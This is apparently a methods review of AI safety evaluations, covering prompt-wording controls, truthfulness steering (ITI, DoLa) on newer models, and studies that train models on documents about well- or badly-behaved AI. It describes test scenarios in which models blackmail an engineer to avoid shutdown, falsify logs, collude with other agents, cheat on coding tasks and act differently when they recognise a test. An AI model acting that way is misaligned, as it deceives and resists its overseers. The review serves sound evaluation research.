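Any method that changes the prompt needs a control for the change in wording. Adding meaningless Latin filler to the prompt raised Qwen's score on mathematics problems by 19.4 points. Evidence about alignment tests is more limited. In a five-day project in mid-2026, researchers took seven prompts from tests of honesty, persuasion and sycophancy and had a language model write 26 variations, from typing errors and formatting to changes of tone. They ran all the prompts on 14 models, collecting 20 answers to each original and four to each variation.

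On the sycophancy test, rewording the prompt changed almost every model's score more than repeating the same prompt did. This pattern was weaker on the persuasion and honesty tests. Hardly any rewording had a consistent effect across models and tests, and changes of tone did not reliably shift scores more than typing errors did. The exception was presenting a question as hypothetical, which consistently made models more sycophantic, especially the less capable ones. This is arguably more than a harmless rewording, because it changes what the user seems to be asking.

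These data don't support a reliable estimate of the effect's size. Each answer on the honesty and persuasion tests was graded pass or fail, so with four answers per prompt, the score moves in steps of 25 percentage points. Many scores were also near 0% or 100%, which left little room for change in one direction. Still, a safety paper that reports a gain of a few points from a new system prompt should show that a neutral prompt of similar length, or the same instruction reworded, doesn't produce an equal gain.

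### When the control itself misleads

A sham control can have real effects, which makes a tie with it harder to interpret. Heap and colleagues acknowledge that a random network still does simple computation, such as preserving patterns in its input, and that an autoencoder might describe this computation faithfully. If so, the autoencoder hasn't failed on the random network, but its high score can't support the claim that the units show what training taught the model.

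Sham steering vectors are particularly hard to keep inert. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. He also found pairs of vectors that each steer towards their own task but, added together, steer towards an unrelated one. A vector made from sentences about bookshelves may therefore affect more than what the model writes about bookshelves. Because a sham that does nothing at one strength may have a large effect at another, researchers need to test their shams at every strength they use for the real vector.

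A control can also hide a real effect if it includes part of what is being tested. If a sham vector carries half of the real ingredient, subtracting its effect removes roughly half of the effect being measured. Heap and colleagues' random networks with trained embeddings have this drawback, because they retain part of what the model learned. Rewording an inoculation prompt thousands of ways may have it too, since this could slow the inoculation as well as remove the fixed text. A test also can't show whether the method is stronger than the sham if both reduce harmful answers to zero.

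Researchers can check a doubtful control on a model whose behaviour they know in advance. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* trained a model to add type hints, which are notes on what kind of data a piece of code expects, during evaluation but not in deployment. Steering against test awareness made the model act as if it were deployed. Type hints have nothing to do with blackmail, so trying the bookshelf vector on a model like this would help show whether such vectors affect how the model recognises a test or affect blackmail in some other way.

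## Truthfulness methods tested on older and weaker models

A method can beat its sham controls even when much of its gain depends on the model that researchers chose to test. In 2023, a steering method called inference-time intervention (ITI) raised the truthfulness test score of Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned version of Meta's small LLaMA-7B model, from 32.5% to 65.1%. Two small instruction-tuned models from 2024 score 61% and 76% on the same test without intervention, and ITI has done little to improve models of that generation.

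A model at 61% has less room to improve than one at 32.5%, but it still fails 39% of the questions. A method as strong as ITI appeared to be in 2023 should fix many of those, so the lack of headroom doesn't seem to fully explain the small gain.

### Questions chosen to catch GPT-3

The test is *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), which has 817 questions in 38 categories, such as health, law and conspiracies. The questions are meant to elicit false claims that are so common in human writing that a model learns to repeat them. For example, GPT-3 answered that you may develop arthritis when asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot.

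TruthfulQA began as a set of questions that some people would answer wrongly. Each was tested several times on the largest GPT-3 model, and those it consistently got right were removed, leaving 437. Another 380 were written using what was learned from this testing, but were not tried on GPT-3 first. More than half of the test therefore consists of questions that a model from 2020 had trouble with.

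An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that always says "No comment" is perfectly truthful. Researchers therefore also judge whether each answer is informative, and most of the scores below combine the two. GPT-3 answered 58% of the questions truthfully at best, and 21% both truthfully and informatively. A person with internet access scored 94% and 87%.

Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones from the same family, which fits the idea that they had learned the misconceptions better. Lin and colleagues checked whether odd phrasing explained this by changing a few words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. Larger models did better than smaller ones on the altered questions.

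Lin and colleagues meant the test for models given none of its questions as examples, because they suspected that such examples would make a model look more truthful than it is. They also warned that the test could overstate or understate how truthful a deployed system is.

### How ITI and DoLa change an answer

Each layer of a language model has several attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) joined each TruthfulQA question to true and false answers and recorded every head's activations at the last token. They then trained a probe on each head to tell true answers from false ones. Many probes did no better than chance, but the best one for LLaMA-7B was right 83.3% of the time. The probes were about 40 points more accurate than the model's own answers, so they concluded that the model had information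 about the truth that it wasn't using.

ITI tries to make the model use it. Li and colleagues kept the 48 heads with the most accurate probes. For each of these, they subtracted the average activation for false answers from the average for true ones, which gave a direction θ. They also measured σ, the standard deviation of the head's activations along that direction. While the model writes, ITI changes the head's output at every token:

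new output = old output + α × σ × θ

The strength α was 15 in the main setting. If α is too high, the model avoids falsehoods by saying "I have no comment" more often.

DoLa, which Chuang and colleagues introduced in the same year, needs no labelled answers. It compares the model's next-token predictions at an early layer and the final layer, and scores each plausible token by how much its log-probability rises between them. The reasoning is that factual knowledge has more influence in later layers. Suppose a model is naming the capital of Australia. The early layer gives "Sydney" a probability of 30% and "Canberra" 5%, and the final layer gives them 45% and 40%. The model would normally answer "Sydney", but DoLa chooses "Canberra" because its probability rose eightfold, while that of "Sydney" rose only by half. DoLa raised LLaMA-7B's score on TruthfulQA by 12 points.

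### The gains of 2023

Li and colleagues tested ITI on LLaMA-7B and on two chatbots that other teams had made from it.

| Model | Without ITI | With ITI | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, a base model | 30.5% | 43.5% | 1.8 |
| Alpaca | 32.5% | 65.1% | 3.9 |
| Vicuna | 51.5% | 74.0% | 2.7 |

In a separate comparison on LLaMA-7B, ITI's directions raised the score to 42.3%, while random directions, used as a control, raised it to only 31.2%. Putting a few TruthfulQA questions and answers in the prompt raised LLaMA-7B's score to 49.5%, 6 points higher than ITI, and using both together gave 51.4%. Li and colleagues did not report the prompting comparison for Alpaca, the model in their abstract.

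ITI also learned its directions from TruthfulQA. Li and colleagues used some of the benchmark's questions to find the directions and others to score the method, but Lin and colleagues did not mean the benchmark to be used this way. When Li and colleagues applied the same directions to multiple-choice versions of three other benchmarks, LLaMA-7B gained between 1.5 and 4.7 points.

Vicuna's result is easy to overlook next to Alpaca's. Its baseline was already above 50%, and ITI still added 22.5 points.

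### Fifteen methods on newer models

*A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Sun, 2026) tests whether the gains from these methods hold on stronger models. It covers four instruction-tuned models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, plus the base version of Llama-3-8B. Most results are for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which score 61.1% and 76.1% on TruthfulQA.

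The 15 methods fall into four groups. Some change only the sampling settings, such as temperature. Others are published methods, including ITI, DoLa and contrastive decoding, which subtracts a weaker model's predictions from a stronger one's. Three are small trained add-ons, and several are prompts that make the model reason step by step or revise its answer.

Sun applied six controls, which later became a reporting checklist:

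- The trained methods learned from 512 examples of another benchmark, HaluEval, so that they could not memorise TruthfulQA.
- Two judge models scored the answers, with several versions of the judging prompt.
- Every method had to compete with a simple change of temperature.
- Separate comparisons covered answers of similar length and answers that weren't refusals.
- Resampling the questions 10,000 times gave confidence intervals.
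- Repeating the evaluation with three random seeds showed how much scores vary by chance, which was about 1.3 points.

The widest comparison used 100 TruthfulQA questions and Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Method | Truthful and informative |
|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 59% |
| Temperature of 0.3 | 61% |
| DoLa, best of seven settings | 58% |
| Contrastive decoding | 57% |
| ITI, best of three strengths | 56% |
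| TRACE-LD, a trained add-on that adjusts token scores | 60% |
| HiddenSteer, a trained add-on | 53% |
| LoRA | 49% |
| Self-critique, in which the model revises its own answer | 71% |

On all 817 questions, TRACE-LD's 1-point gain became a 2-point loss, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.9 to +1.1. Self-critique produced a statistically significant gain of 3.1 points. Sun found no significant gain from any method that adjusts tokens or activations.

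Asking the model to reason step by step before answering did much better on most of the benchmarks. TriviaQA, in the last row, tests general knowledge.

| Benchmark | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | With reasoning | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 61.1% | 73.0% | 76.1% | 75.5% |
| HaluEval | 36.6% | 56.0% | 39.0% | 68.5% |
| TriviaQA | 75.6% | 81.2% | 62.8% | 78.8% |

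Longer answers don't explain the improvement. When Sun also told Llama-3-8B-Instruct to think briefly and answer in one or two sentences, it scored 75% with answers less than half as long as the unmodified model's.

### What the 2023 result predicts for a stronger model

The odds ratio can test the headroom explanation because it allows for the smaller gains possible from a higher baseline. ITI multiplied Alpaca's odds of a good answer by about 3.9. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's baseline of 61% means odds of 1.56, and multiplying these by 3.9 gives 6.1, or a score of about 86%. If headroom were the only difference between the two models, ITI should have raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score by about 25 points.

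The modified model scored 56%, against 59% for the unmodified model on the same 100 questions. Sun's table gives the difference as −2.0, but the two scores differ by 3. If we treat the two runs as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the change is about −17 to +11 points. Applied to a baseline of 59%, Alpaca's odds ratio gives a predicted gain of 26 points and Vicuna's gives 20, both far outside the interval. LLaMA-7B's ratio, the smallest of the three, gives 12.6 points, which is just outside it.

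A hundred questions are enough to show that ITI did not have the same effect on this model as on Alpaca. Something besides the smaller room for improvement must have changed.

Sun suggests that alignment training has already made most of the improvements these methods can make. On this view, ITI helped Alpaca with questions where the model had the right information but repeated a misconception, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct has already learned to get those right and the questions it still fails need reasoning. This would explain why step-by-step prompts help and steering doesn't, but Sun did not check which questions each method fixed.

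### Weak points in Sun's study

ITI could also have failed because Sun's steering was too weak. Sun tried strengths of 0.5, 1 and 5, while Li and colleagues used 15. If both implementations scale the strength in the same way, Sun's strongest setting was a third of the original. Steering that is too weak would leave the score close to the baseline, as happened here.

Sun wrote new versions of ITI and DoLa because, according to the paper, the official code doesn't support Llama 3. That seems to be out of date for ITI, whose public code page, likenneth's *honest_llama*, has listed runs on Llama 3 models since August 2024.

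The abstract says that no token-level method gained significantly on the full benchmark, but of these methods, the paper reports results for all 817 questions only for TRACE-LD and the change of temperature. Sun gives 4.8 points as the smallest effect the study could reliably detect, but ties this figure to 817 questions in one place and 200 in another. The confidence interval for TRACE-LD implies a limit of about 4.3 points with 817 questions and 8.7 with 200, so 4.8 fits the full benchmark better. With 100 questions, the limit would be around 12 points. The study therefore can't rule out a useful gain of 5 or 10 points from ITI or DoLa.

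Some of the paper's numbers contradict each other. Its main example is a trained add-on that gained 7.5 points but lost 2.0 under strict controls. Sun attributes the 7.5-point gain to contamination, because about 27% of TruthfulQA was in the training data, but one table shows a loss of 1.5 points at 27% overlap. Sun doesn't explain the difference, so the size of the contamination effect is unknown. Sun also reports that contrastive decoding scored 66% at its weakest setting, which is higher than the unmodified model's score, but the main table lists only a stronger setting that scored 57%.

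The evidence for the prompting methods also has problems, because some of it comes from only 200 questions. Self-critique raised scores by 12.5 points on 200 questions but by 3.1 on all 817. If the 200 were part of the 817 and nothing else changed, the other 617 questions showed almost no gain. The 12-point gain from step-by-step reasoning on TruthfulQA also comes from 200 questions, so it might shrink in the same way. Step-by-step reasoning probably still helps, because both models made large gains on the other two benchmarks.

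### Other tests of ITI on instruction-tuned models

*TruthFlow* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested ITI and DoLa on six instruction-tuned models, using half of TruthfulQA for training and the other 409 questions for scoring. ITI changed the combined score by between −5.7 and +3.1 points, and DoLa by between −2.0 and +2.9. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ITI raised the score from 48.0% to 49.3%, whereas applying the odds ratio from Alpaca would give 78%. This is better evidence than Sun's that the original effect has gone, because the sample is four times as large and the directions came from TruthfulQA itself.

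ITI lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's combined score by between 8.6 and 17.7 points on three other benchmarks (HaluEval, Natural Questions and TriviaQA) when Wang and colleagues asked the model to write its own answers. Li and colleagues had found small gains on the last two, but their tests involved choosing between given answers.

Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *REAL*, found that ITI also fails on some base models, so instruction tuning can't be the whole reason for the failure. On multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, ITI lowered the Qwen2.5-7B base model's score from 39.5% to 30.7%. They suspect grouped-query attention, a newer design in which several heads share part of their computation. This explanation doesn't fit the pattern across models well, since Llama-3-8B-Instruct has the newer design and gained slightly in Wang and colleagues' tests, while Llama-2-13B-Chat has the older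 one and lost 5.4 points.

The choice of heads may matter more. Zhan and colleagues replaced ITI's simple probes with a more elaborate ranking method, which selected almost entirely different heads in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Intervening on these heads raised the share of truthful answers from 76.1% to 80.6%, whereas using ITI's choice lowered it to 57.5%. With about 400 test questions, the 4.5-point gain could be due to chance, but the 23.1-point difference between the two sets of heads is much too large for that.

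Instruction-tuned models also appear to retain directions related to truth. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025), a direction taken from a base model worked about as well on the instruction-tuned version as that version's own direction. Steering with the base model's direction could make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reject the statement that Paris is in France. This shows that an instruction-tuned model can still respond to steering along these directions, but not that steering would make its answers more accurate.

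Three teams have tested ITI on Llama-2-7B-Chat, and their results differ widely. The table gives the share of answers that were truthful, whether or not they were informative.

| Judge model | Without ITI | With ITI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 33.3% | 54.6% |
| GPT-4 | 49.4% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 56.4% | 57.6% |

The first row comes from Zhan and colleagues, the second from Wang and colleagues, and the third from *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026). ITI gained 21 points in the test where the unmodified model scored 33%, and about 1 point or less in the others, so anyone who saw only the first row would conclude that ITI works well on this model. The chatbot was the same each time, so its low score in the first row must come from the prompts, the judge or other settings. Informativeness ratings varied even more, with 5%, 90% and 26% of the unmodified model's answers rated as informative.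 The teams also configured ITI separately, which could explain part of the difference in gains.

Other steering methods have improved instruction-tuned models on TruthfulQA. *Probe-Free Low-Rank Activation Intervention* (2025) reports one that raised Llama-2-13B-Chat from 51.9% to 60.7%. Wang and colleagues' own method, which computes a separate vector for each question, raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 48.0% to 61.2%. Sun measured 61.1% for the same model without steering, but with a different judge, so this doesn't mean that the gain is false. However, the method added at most 1.1 points on HaluEval, Natural Questions and TriviaQA, so most of the gain seems to be specific to TruthfulQA.

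### Honesty under pressure

The best recent case for steering instruction-tuned models comes from MASK, a benchmark that measures honesty separately from knowledge. It uses a neutral question to find out what a model believes about a fact, then checks whether the answer changes when the model has a reason to lie.

In *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025) steered seven instruction-tuned models that scored between 14.0 and 28.2 on MASK without steering. They computed a vector for every layer from pairs of prompts that told the model to act honestly or dishonestly. They applied the vectors at strengths that followed a bell curve across the layers, peaking in the middle. All seven models improved, by 6.5 to 17.2 points. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained the most, rising from 20.8 to 38.0.

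The team chose its settings on a quarter of MASK and then reported the average over the whole benchmark, including that quarter. This probably inflated the gains only a little. The overlap could explain the whole 17.2-point gain only if the score on that quarter rose by 69 points and the score on the rest stayed the same.

A more serious problem is that Góral and colleagues made their vectors from prompts that tell a model to be honest, but don't report the effect of putting such an instruction in the system prompt. Their controls spread the same vectors over the layers randomly or evenly instead of in a bell curve, and these did worse. This supports using the bell curve, but it doesn't show how much a random direction would have changed the score.

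Even so, the result counts against the view that steering only works on old or untuned models. MASK may suit steering better than TruthfulQA does, because a model that contradicts its own earlier answer can evidently produce a different one. ITI was designed for failures of this kind. If newer models fail TruthfulQA questions mainly because they lack a fact or haven't reasoned enough about the question, steering them towards honesty would not help.

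### A case where base models hid a benefit

Testing on the wrong model can also make a method look worse than it is. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) addresses a reproducibility problem. A model that always picks its most probable token should give the same answer to the same prompt every time, but servers process several users' requests together, and the number of requests slightly changes how the numbers are rounded. When the top two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

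They trained models to widen the gap between the top two tokens. An existing safeguard recomputes every token whose gap falls below a threshold, so a successful method should reduce the number of tokens that need recomputing. Their first attempt, tested with a base model on general text, showed no reduction at any threshold. The base model's gap was small almost everywhere, and around 88% of its tokens needed recomputing. For two base models with 7 billion weights, the figure was about 80%, so the first model's small size wasn't the main reason.

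The next experiment used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct to solve mathematics word problems. At the same threshold as before, 40.9% of tokens needed checking. Compared with a model fine-tuned on the same problems without the new penalty, the method reduced the number of checks by 14 to 19% at lower thresholds. The share of answers that changed when the model processed requests in a group fell from 53.8% to 38.1%, but accuracy also fell, from 35.9% to 33.1%. The baseline was fair because ordinary fine-tuning had already reduced the number of changed tokens by 22% in an earlier experiment.

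Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty conclude that testing on base models with general text will understate the benefit of any method of this kind. They changed the model, the text and the task together, so their experiment can't show which of the three had hidden the benefit. The benefit was also narrow, since the model trained on mathematics still needed about as many checks when writing code as it had before the training.

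## Training on documents about well-behaved AI, and a test at larger scale

Researchers can see more easily where a gain holds if they keep the method fixed and move the test away from the training data one step at a time, instead of changing everything at once as Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty did. Two 2026 studies together come close to doing this for a single set of training documents.

The effects of training can transfer narrowly or broadly. Suppose a team trains a model on documents in which an AI declines to deceive its developers. The easiest test puts the model in the same situations as the documents. A harder one uses new situations but keeps the format, such as a choice between two listed actions. In open chat, the model has to write its own answer instead of choosing from a list. In agent tasks, it works through many steps with software tools, and the chance to misbehave comes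 up in the middle of other work. A safety team cares most about chat and agent tasks, because that is how people use these models.

### Four models with different reading about AI

Web text contains a lot of fiction and research about AI systems that deceive or attack people. A model trained on this text might expect AIs to behave badly, and then behave that way itself when developers tell it it is an AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) call this self-fulfilling misalignment in *Alignment Pretraining*. They tested this by training four models, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens.

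One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on similar text from which a keyword filter had removed most discussion of AI. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, that described AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs took the harmful action in one model's documents and the good action in the other's. The documents imitated news articles, research papers, lecture transcripts and film plots, and explained why the AI had avoided the alternative.

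The team tested the models on 4,174 questions that Claude Opus 4.5 had written from AI safety material. Each question describes a situation and offers one aligned and one misaligned action. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The team asked every question in four wordings and both answer orders.

Of these questions, 2,671 came from articles, essays and podcasts, and 1,503 came from a textbook. The team based its synthetic documents only on the article questions. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action, first as a base model and then after instruction and preference tuning, with a system prompt telling it to be helpful, honest and harmless.

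| What the model read | Articles, base | Textbook, base | Articles, tuned | Textbook, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| Text with AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Added documents on misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Added documents on well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |

The main result is a drop in misaligned behaviour from 45% to 9%. An enthusiastic review, *Alignment Pretraining Shows Promise*, describes this as a roughly five-fold reduction, and the difference after tuning as roughly four-fold. Both ratios are correct for these models, but they depend on how badly the untreated model did.

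### A baseline close to guessing

The untreated base model's 45% is close to the 50% it would get by guessing or by always picking the same letter. It had the strongest preference for one position of the four models, so part of its 45% may come from the order of the answers rather than a leaning towards harm.

A modest amount of text could also move the untreated model's score a long way in either direction. In further runs, Tice and colleagues trained that model on another billion tokens, half of them from synthetic documents. Documents on well-behaved AI lowered its misaligned choices to 0.9%, while documents on misbehaving AI raised them to 73.5%. The score would probably have been harder to move if the model had already given firm answers. Still, the 0.9% rate means that the documents on well-behaved AI did give the model a clear preference on this test.

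The 34% baseline after tuning looks poor compared with other models of about the same size. The team ran three of these models on the article questions, with and without the helpful, honest and harmless prompt.

| Tuned model | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 35% | 34% |
| Added documents on well-behaved AI | 13% | 9% |
| Llama-2 7B | 44% | 19% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 17% | 8% |
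| OLMo-3 7B | 15% | 13% |

OLMo-2 scored slightly better than the treated model without training on any of the special documents. The written instruction more than halved the misaligned choices of Llama-2 and OLMo-2 but barely changed those of the untreated model. Because this simple baseline works on other models but looks useless here, the documents seem more necessary than they might be elsewhere.

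The outside models had some advantages. Llama-2, for example, trained on about four times as much text. Tice and colleagues also note that their tuning data dealt mainly with misuse, such as toxic requests, rather than deception or power-seeking. But they took that data from OLMo-3, which scored 13%, so the data can't fully explain the 34%. OLMo-3 also went through reinforcement learning, which the team left out of its own training.

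The odds ratio between the untreated and treated models after tuning is about 4.9. If the documents reduced OLMo-3's odds of choosing the misaligned action by the same factor, its rate would fall from 13% to about 3%, a drop of 10 points instead of 24. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time with the same system prompt, so the documents could lower its rate by less than one point on this test.

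### What the held-out questions can show

For each article question, the model had read an average of about 2,800 documents in which an AI faced a similar situation and acted well, so it could have scored well just by learning those answers. The team wrote no documents for the textbook questions, yet misaligned choices on them still fell from 40% to 6%. The model must therefore have learned more than the answers to particular questions.

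It is harder to say how broadly the model learned the lesson. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both the old and new questions, in the same format and on overlapping topics. The wording may also reveal the answer. In several of the published examples, the aligned option includes a drawback introduced by "even though", while the misaligned option includes a justification introduced by "since". A model that had learned to prefer the first pattern would do well on both sets. Nobody has shown that this happened, but the similar drops, 34 points on the new questions and 36 on the old ones, could mean either that the lesson was broad or that the two sets are almost the same test.

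Some of the team's other experiments suggest that the training had a fairly narrow effect. Fiction about kind AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, worked much less well than the synthetic documents. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that the synthetic documents' similarity to the test questions may be the main reason. They also note that much of a story is plot and scenery, so the model learns less about the AI from each page. The four models differed little on a Big Five personality test.

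The study also tested free-form answers after fine-tuning all four models on bad medical, financial or sports advice, which is known to make models misbehave on unrelated topics too. All four models misbehaved in this way, and none of the pretraining mixes consistently protected against it. This is a severe test because the fine-tuning worked directly against good behaviour, so a model could fail it and still behave better than the others in ordinary chat.

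### The same documents, added at the end

When the team released an early version of the work, a reader asked for a simpler comparison that would fine-tune the ordinary pretrained model on the same documents and then apply the usual tuning. He guessed that the content of the documents mattered more than when they were added to training. The team wanted to try this but also argued for adding the documents early, because developers may prefer to save the last steps of training for improving a model's abilities.

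The run with the extra billion tokens comes close to what the reader proposed. After tuning, and with the same system prompt, that model chose the misaligned action 9.4% of the time. The model trained on such documents throughout, with about eleven times as many tokens from them, chose it 9.3% of the time. On this test, then, a developer could get the same benefit by training an existing model on the documents. This would save money, since training even one of these small models from scratch cost about $35,000.

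The study still doesn't compare training on documents with training on chat examples. An instruction-tuned model could learn to behave well from conversations in which an assistant refuses to deceive people or seize power, but Tice and colleagues' tuning data contained few such conversations. Their results therefore can't show whether half a billion tokens of documents work better than a much smaller set of such conversations.

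### OpenAI's test on a larger model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes a test of the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025. The researchers added the documents in midtraining, a stage between pretraining and later tuning. They trained one copy of the model on 340 million tokens about well-behaved AI and another on the same amount about misbehaving AI, and gave a third copy no midtraining.

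All three models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and other reasoning questions. The researchers left out safety training so that it wouldn't mask or amplify the effect of the documents. The models scored similarly on science and programming tests, so a difference in ability is unlikely to explain differences in behaviour.

| Degree of transfer | What OpenAI found |
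|---|---|
| Same questions (articles) | Documents on well-behaved AI did best, no documents came second, documents on misbehaving AI did worst |
| New questions (textbook) | Smaller differences |
| Open chat, seven tests | Both kinds of document matched or beat no documents, with no consistent difference between the two |
| Agent tasks | No significant difference on average |

On the article questions, all three models chose the aligned action much more often than Tice and colleagues' models had, and the gaps between them were smaller. Scores that high leave less room for differences, so some narrowing is expected. OpenAI also had the models reason before answering, which may have raised all three scores.

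The post is somewhat inconsistent about how long the effect lasted. According to its introduction, the harm from documents about misbehaving AI tends to disappear after reasoning training, even on questions close to the training data. According to the results section, however, the three models differed clearly on the article questions, and scores for the untreated model and the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI stayed flat or fell slightly during reinforcement learning. The results fit better with an effect that persists on familiar questions and fades on unfamiliar ones.

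The chat tests included compliance with OpenAI's published rules for its models, deception in selected real conversations, and a scenario in which the model can blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. In the blackmail scenario, training on documents about well-behaved AI gave a better result than training on documents about misbehaving AI. It gave a worse result on a test of concern for human well-being in fields such as health and law. The two kinds of document led to similar scores on the other five tests.

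In the agent tests, models had opportunities to break rules secretly, or to cheat on coding problems that could not be solved honestly. The model trained on documents about well-behaved AI did best on tests for colluding with other agents and falsifying logs, but worst on one that involved checking long documents. On both the chat and agent tests, further reinforcement learning changed the scores more than the choice of documents did.

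### An untreated model that skipped the extra text

On the chat tests, the model trained on documents about misbehaving AI behaved as well as the untreated model or better. If documents about well-behaved AI work by showing the model how an AI should act, then documents about misbehaving AI should have made it behave worse. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document make AI misbehaviour more salient, so the model learns good behaviour faster in later training.

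The design can't confirm this because the untreated model was trained on no additional text, so its differences from the others could come from the amount of training or the subject of the documents. A fourth copy trained on 340 million tokens about something else, such as gardening, would have separated these effects. Without that control, the fairest comparison is between the two kinds of document, which had the same length, format and subject. That comparison shows no consistent benefit from good examples over bad ones outside the multiple-choice questions.

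Tice and colleagues had a similarly surprising result. After tuning, the model that had read about misbehaving AI throughout its training chose the misaligned action 21% of the time, compared with 34% for the untreated model. So documents with the opposite message produced about half of the 24-point gain. But when the team added these documents only in midtraining or afterwards, the tuned models chose the misaligned action about 42% of the time, more often than the untreated model. OpenAI added its documents in midtraining and still found no harm on the chat tests, so the two studies disagree about when bad examples help.

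OpenAI's negative result has other limits. It comes from one run per condition, with documents added only in midtraining. The timing alone is unlikely to explain the failure, because late documents worked well in the smaller models, but the number of documents might. Spread evenly, the 230,000 documents come to about 86 per article question, compared with about 2,800 for Tice and colleagues' main model. OpenAI also warns that training on so much text about AI safety could make a model better at recognizing tests, which would make a good score less reassuring.

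The original team built the dataset in about three days to answer a narrow question, and expects better documents to do more for agents. OpenAI is also still interested in other versions of the method. But its test shows that a 36-point gain on two-option questions poorly predicted how the same documents would affect a larger model in chat or agent work.

### Documents that did improve agents

Two months later, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) reported in *Teaching Claude Why* that a different set of documents had improved agents considerably. They trained models on documents about the constitution Anthropic wrote to describe Claude's values, and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. In a test where the model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail, so the model had to apply what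 it had learned to a very different situation.

Differences in content may explain why these documents worked and the earlier ones didn't. Tice and colleagues' documents mostly show an AI choosing correctly in a particular scenario, while Anthropic's devote more space to the character and reasons behind such choices. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that such documents can also change what a model learns from later examples. Two models with identical fine-tuning adopted different values because they had first been trained on documents about different sets of principles.

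The two companies' results are only loosely comparable, however. Anthropic's gains lasted through reinforcement learning that targeted harmlessness, whereas OpenAI's reinforcement learning targeted mathematics and code. For the experiment with stories alone, Kutasov and colleagues describe a baseline that skips the documents, as OpenAI's did. The 65% also comes from an experimental model. Claude Opus 4.5, which had Anthropic's full safety training, scored 0% on these agent tests, so they could not measure any further improvement in that model.

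Kutasov and colleagues also trained on the kind of chat examples missing from the first study. They started with thousands of scenarios much like the test, in which an assistant declines to do something unethical. This lowered Claude Sonnet 4's average misbehaviour rate across three agent tests from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also explained the assistant's values, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with a larger set.

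They then used conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. These look much less like the tests, because the assistant has no tools and nothing to gain. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations worked as well on the three agent tests as training on 85 million tokens of the near-copies. The conversations also produced the best overall result on a broader automated audit of the model's behaviour, where the near-copies had helped little. The agent tests alone would not have shown this difference.

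Sonnet 4 and the model with the 65% blackmail rate had different starting points, so these results don't prove that conversations work better than documents. But they do make conversations a serious baseline for document training, since the 3 million tokens of conversations were less than 1% of what OpenAI used for its documents.

### Later tests with matched text

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) added the control that OpenAI's test lacked. In their main experiments, this was a model trained on the same amount of unrelated text. They invented a world in which a model assigns ships to trade routes, either by following a charter of seven rules or by maximising profit. The models had up to 110 billion parameters and were midtrained on up to a billion tokens.

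The team fine-tuned a model on examples where the charter and profit led to the same choice, then tested it where they conflicted. A model trained on documents about the charter followed it 90% of the time. The team then replaced 164 of the 8,192 fine-tuning examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured profit over the charter. With these examples included, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. It still discussed and endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, so a chat test would have missed the drop.

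Another experiment tested whether the documents could teach rules that the fine-tuning never demonstrated. The largest model followed two such rules 53% of the time after training on documents about them, compared with 19% for the control. For a 27-billion-weight model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The matched control makes these gains more convincing than they would be against a model that had skipped the stage, but neither model followed the rules reliably. The gains shrank when the team removed examples of the rules in action from the documents and left only descriptions.

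The type of later training also mattered. In one model, documents about the charter raised charter-following by 34 points over the control after supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. The control in this experiment was trained on less text. Baines and colleagues mostly ran each condition once, and choosing ships in an invented world is very different from blackmail. Their results still give a plausible reason why documents might work in one company's training and fail in another's.

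Researchers from both original teams later collaborated on a related method, described in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026). They used documents to teach a model that unsafe behaviour belongs only in a special context, marked by a new token. They then fine-tuned the model on harmful advice with that token in the system prompt, and tested it without the token. This resembles inoculation prompting, except that the model learns what the token means before fine-tuning.

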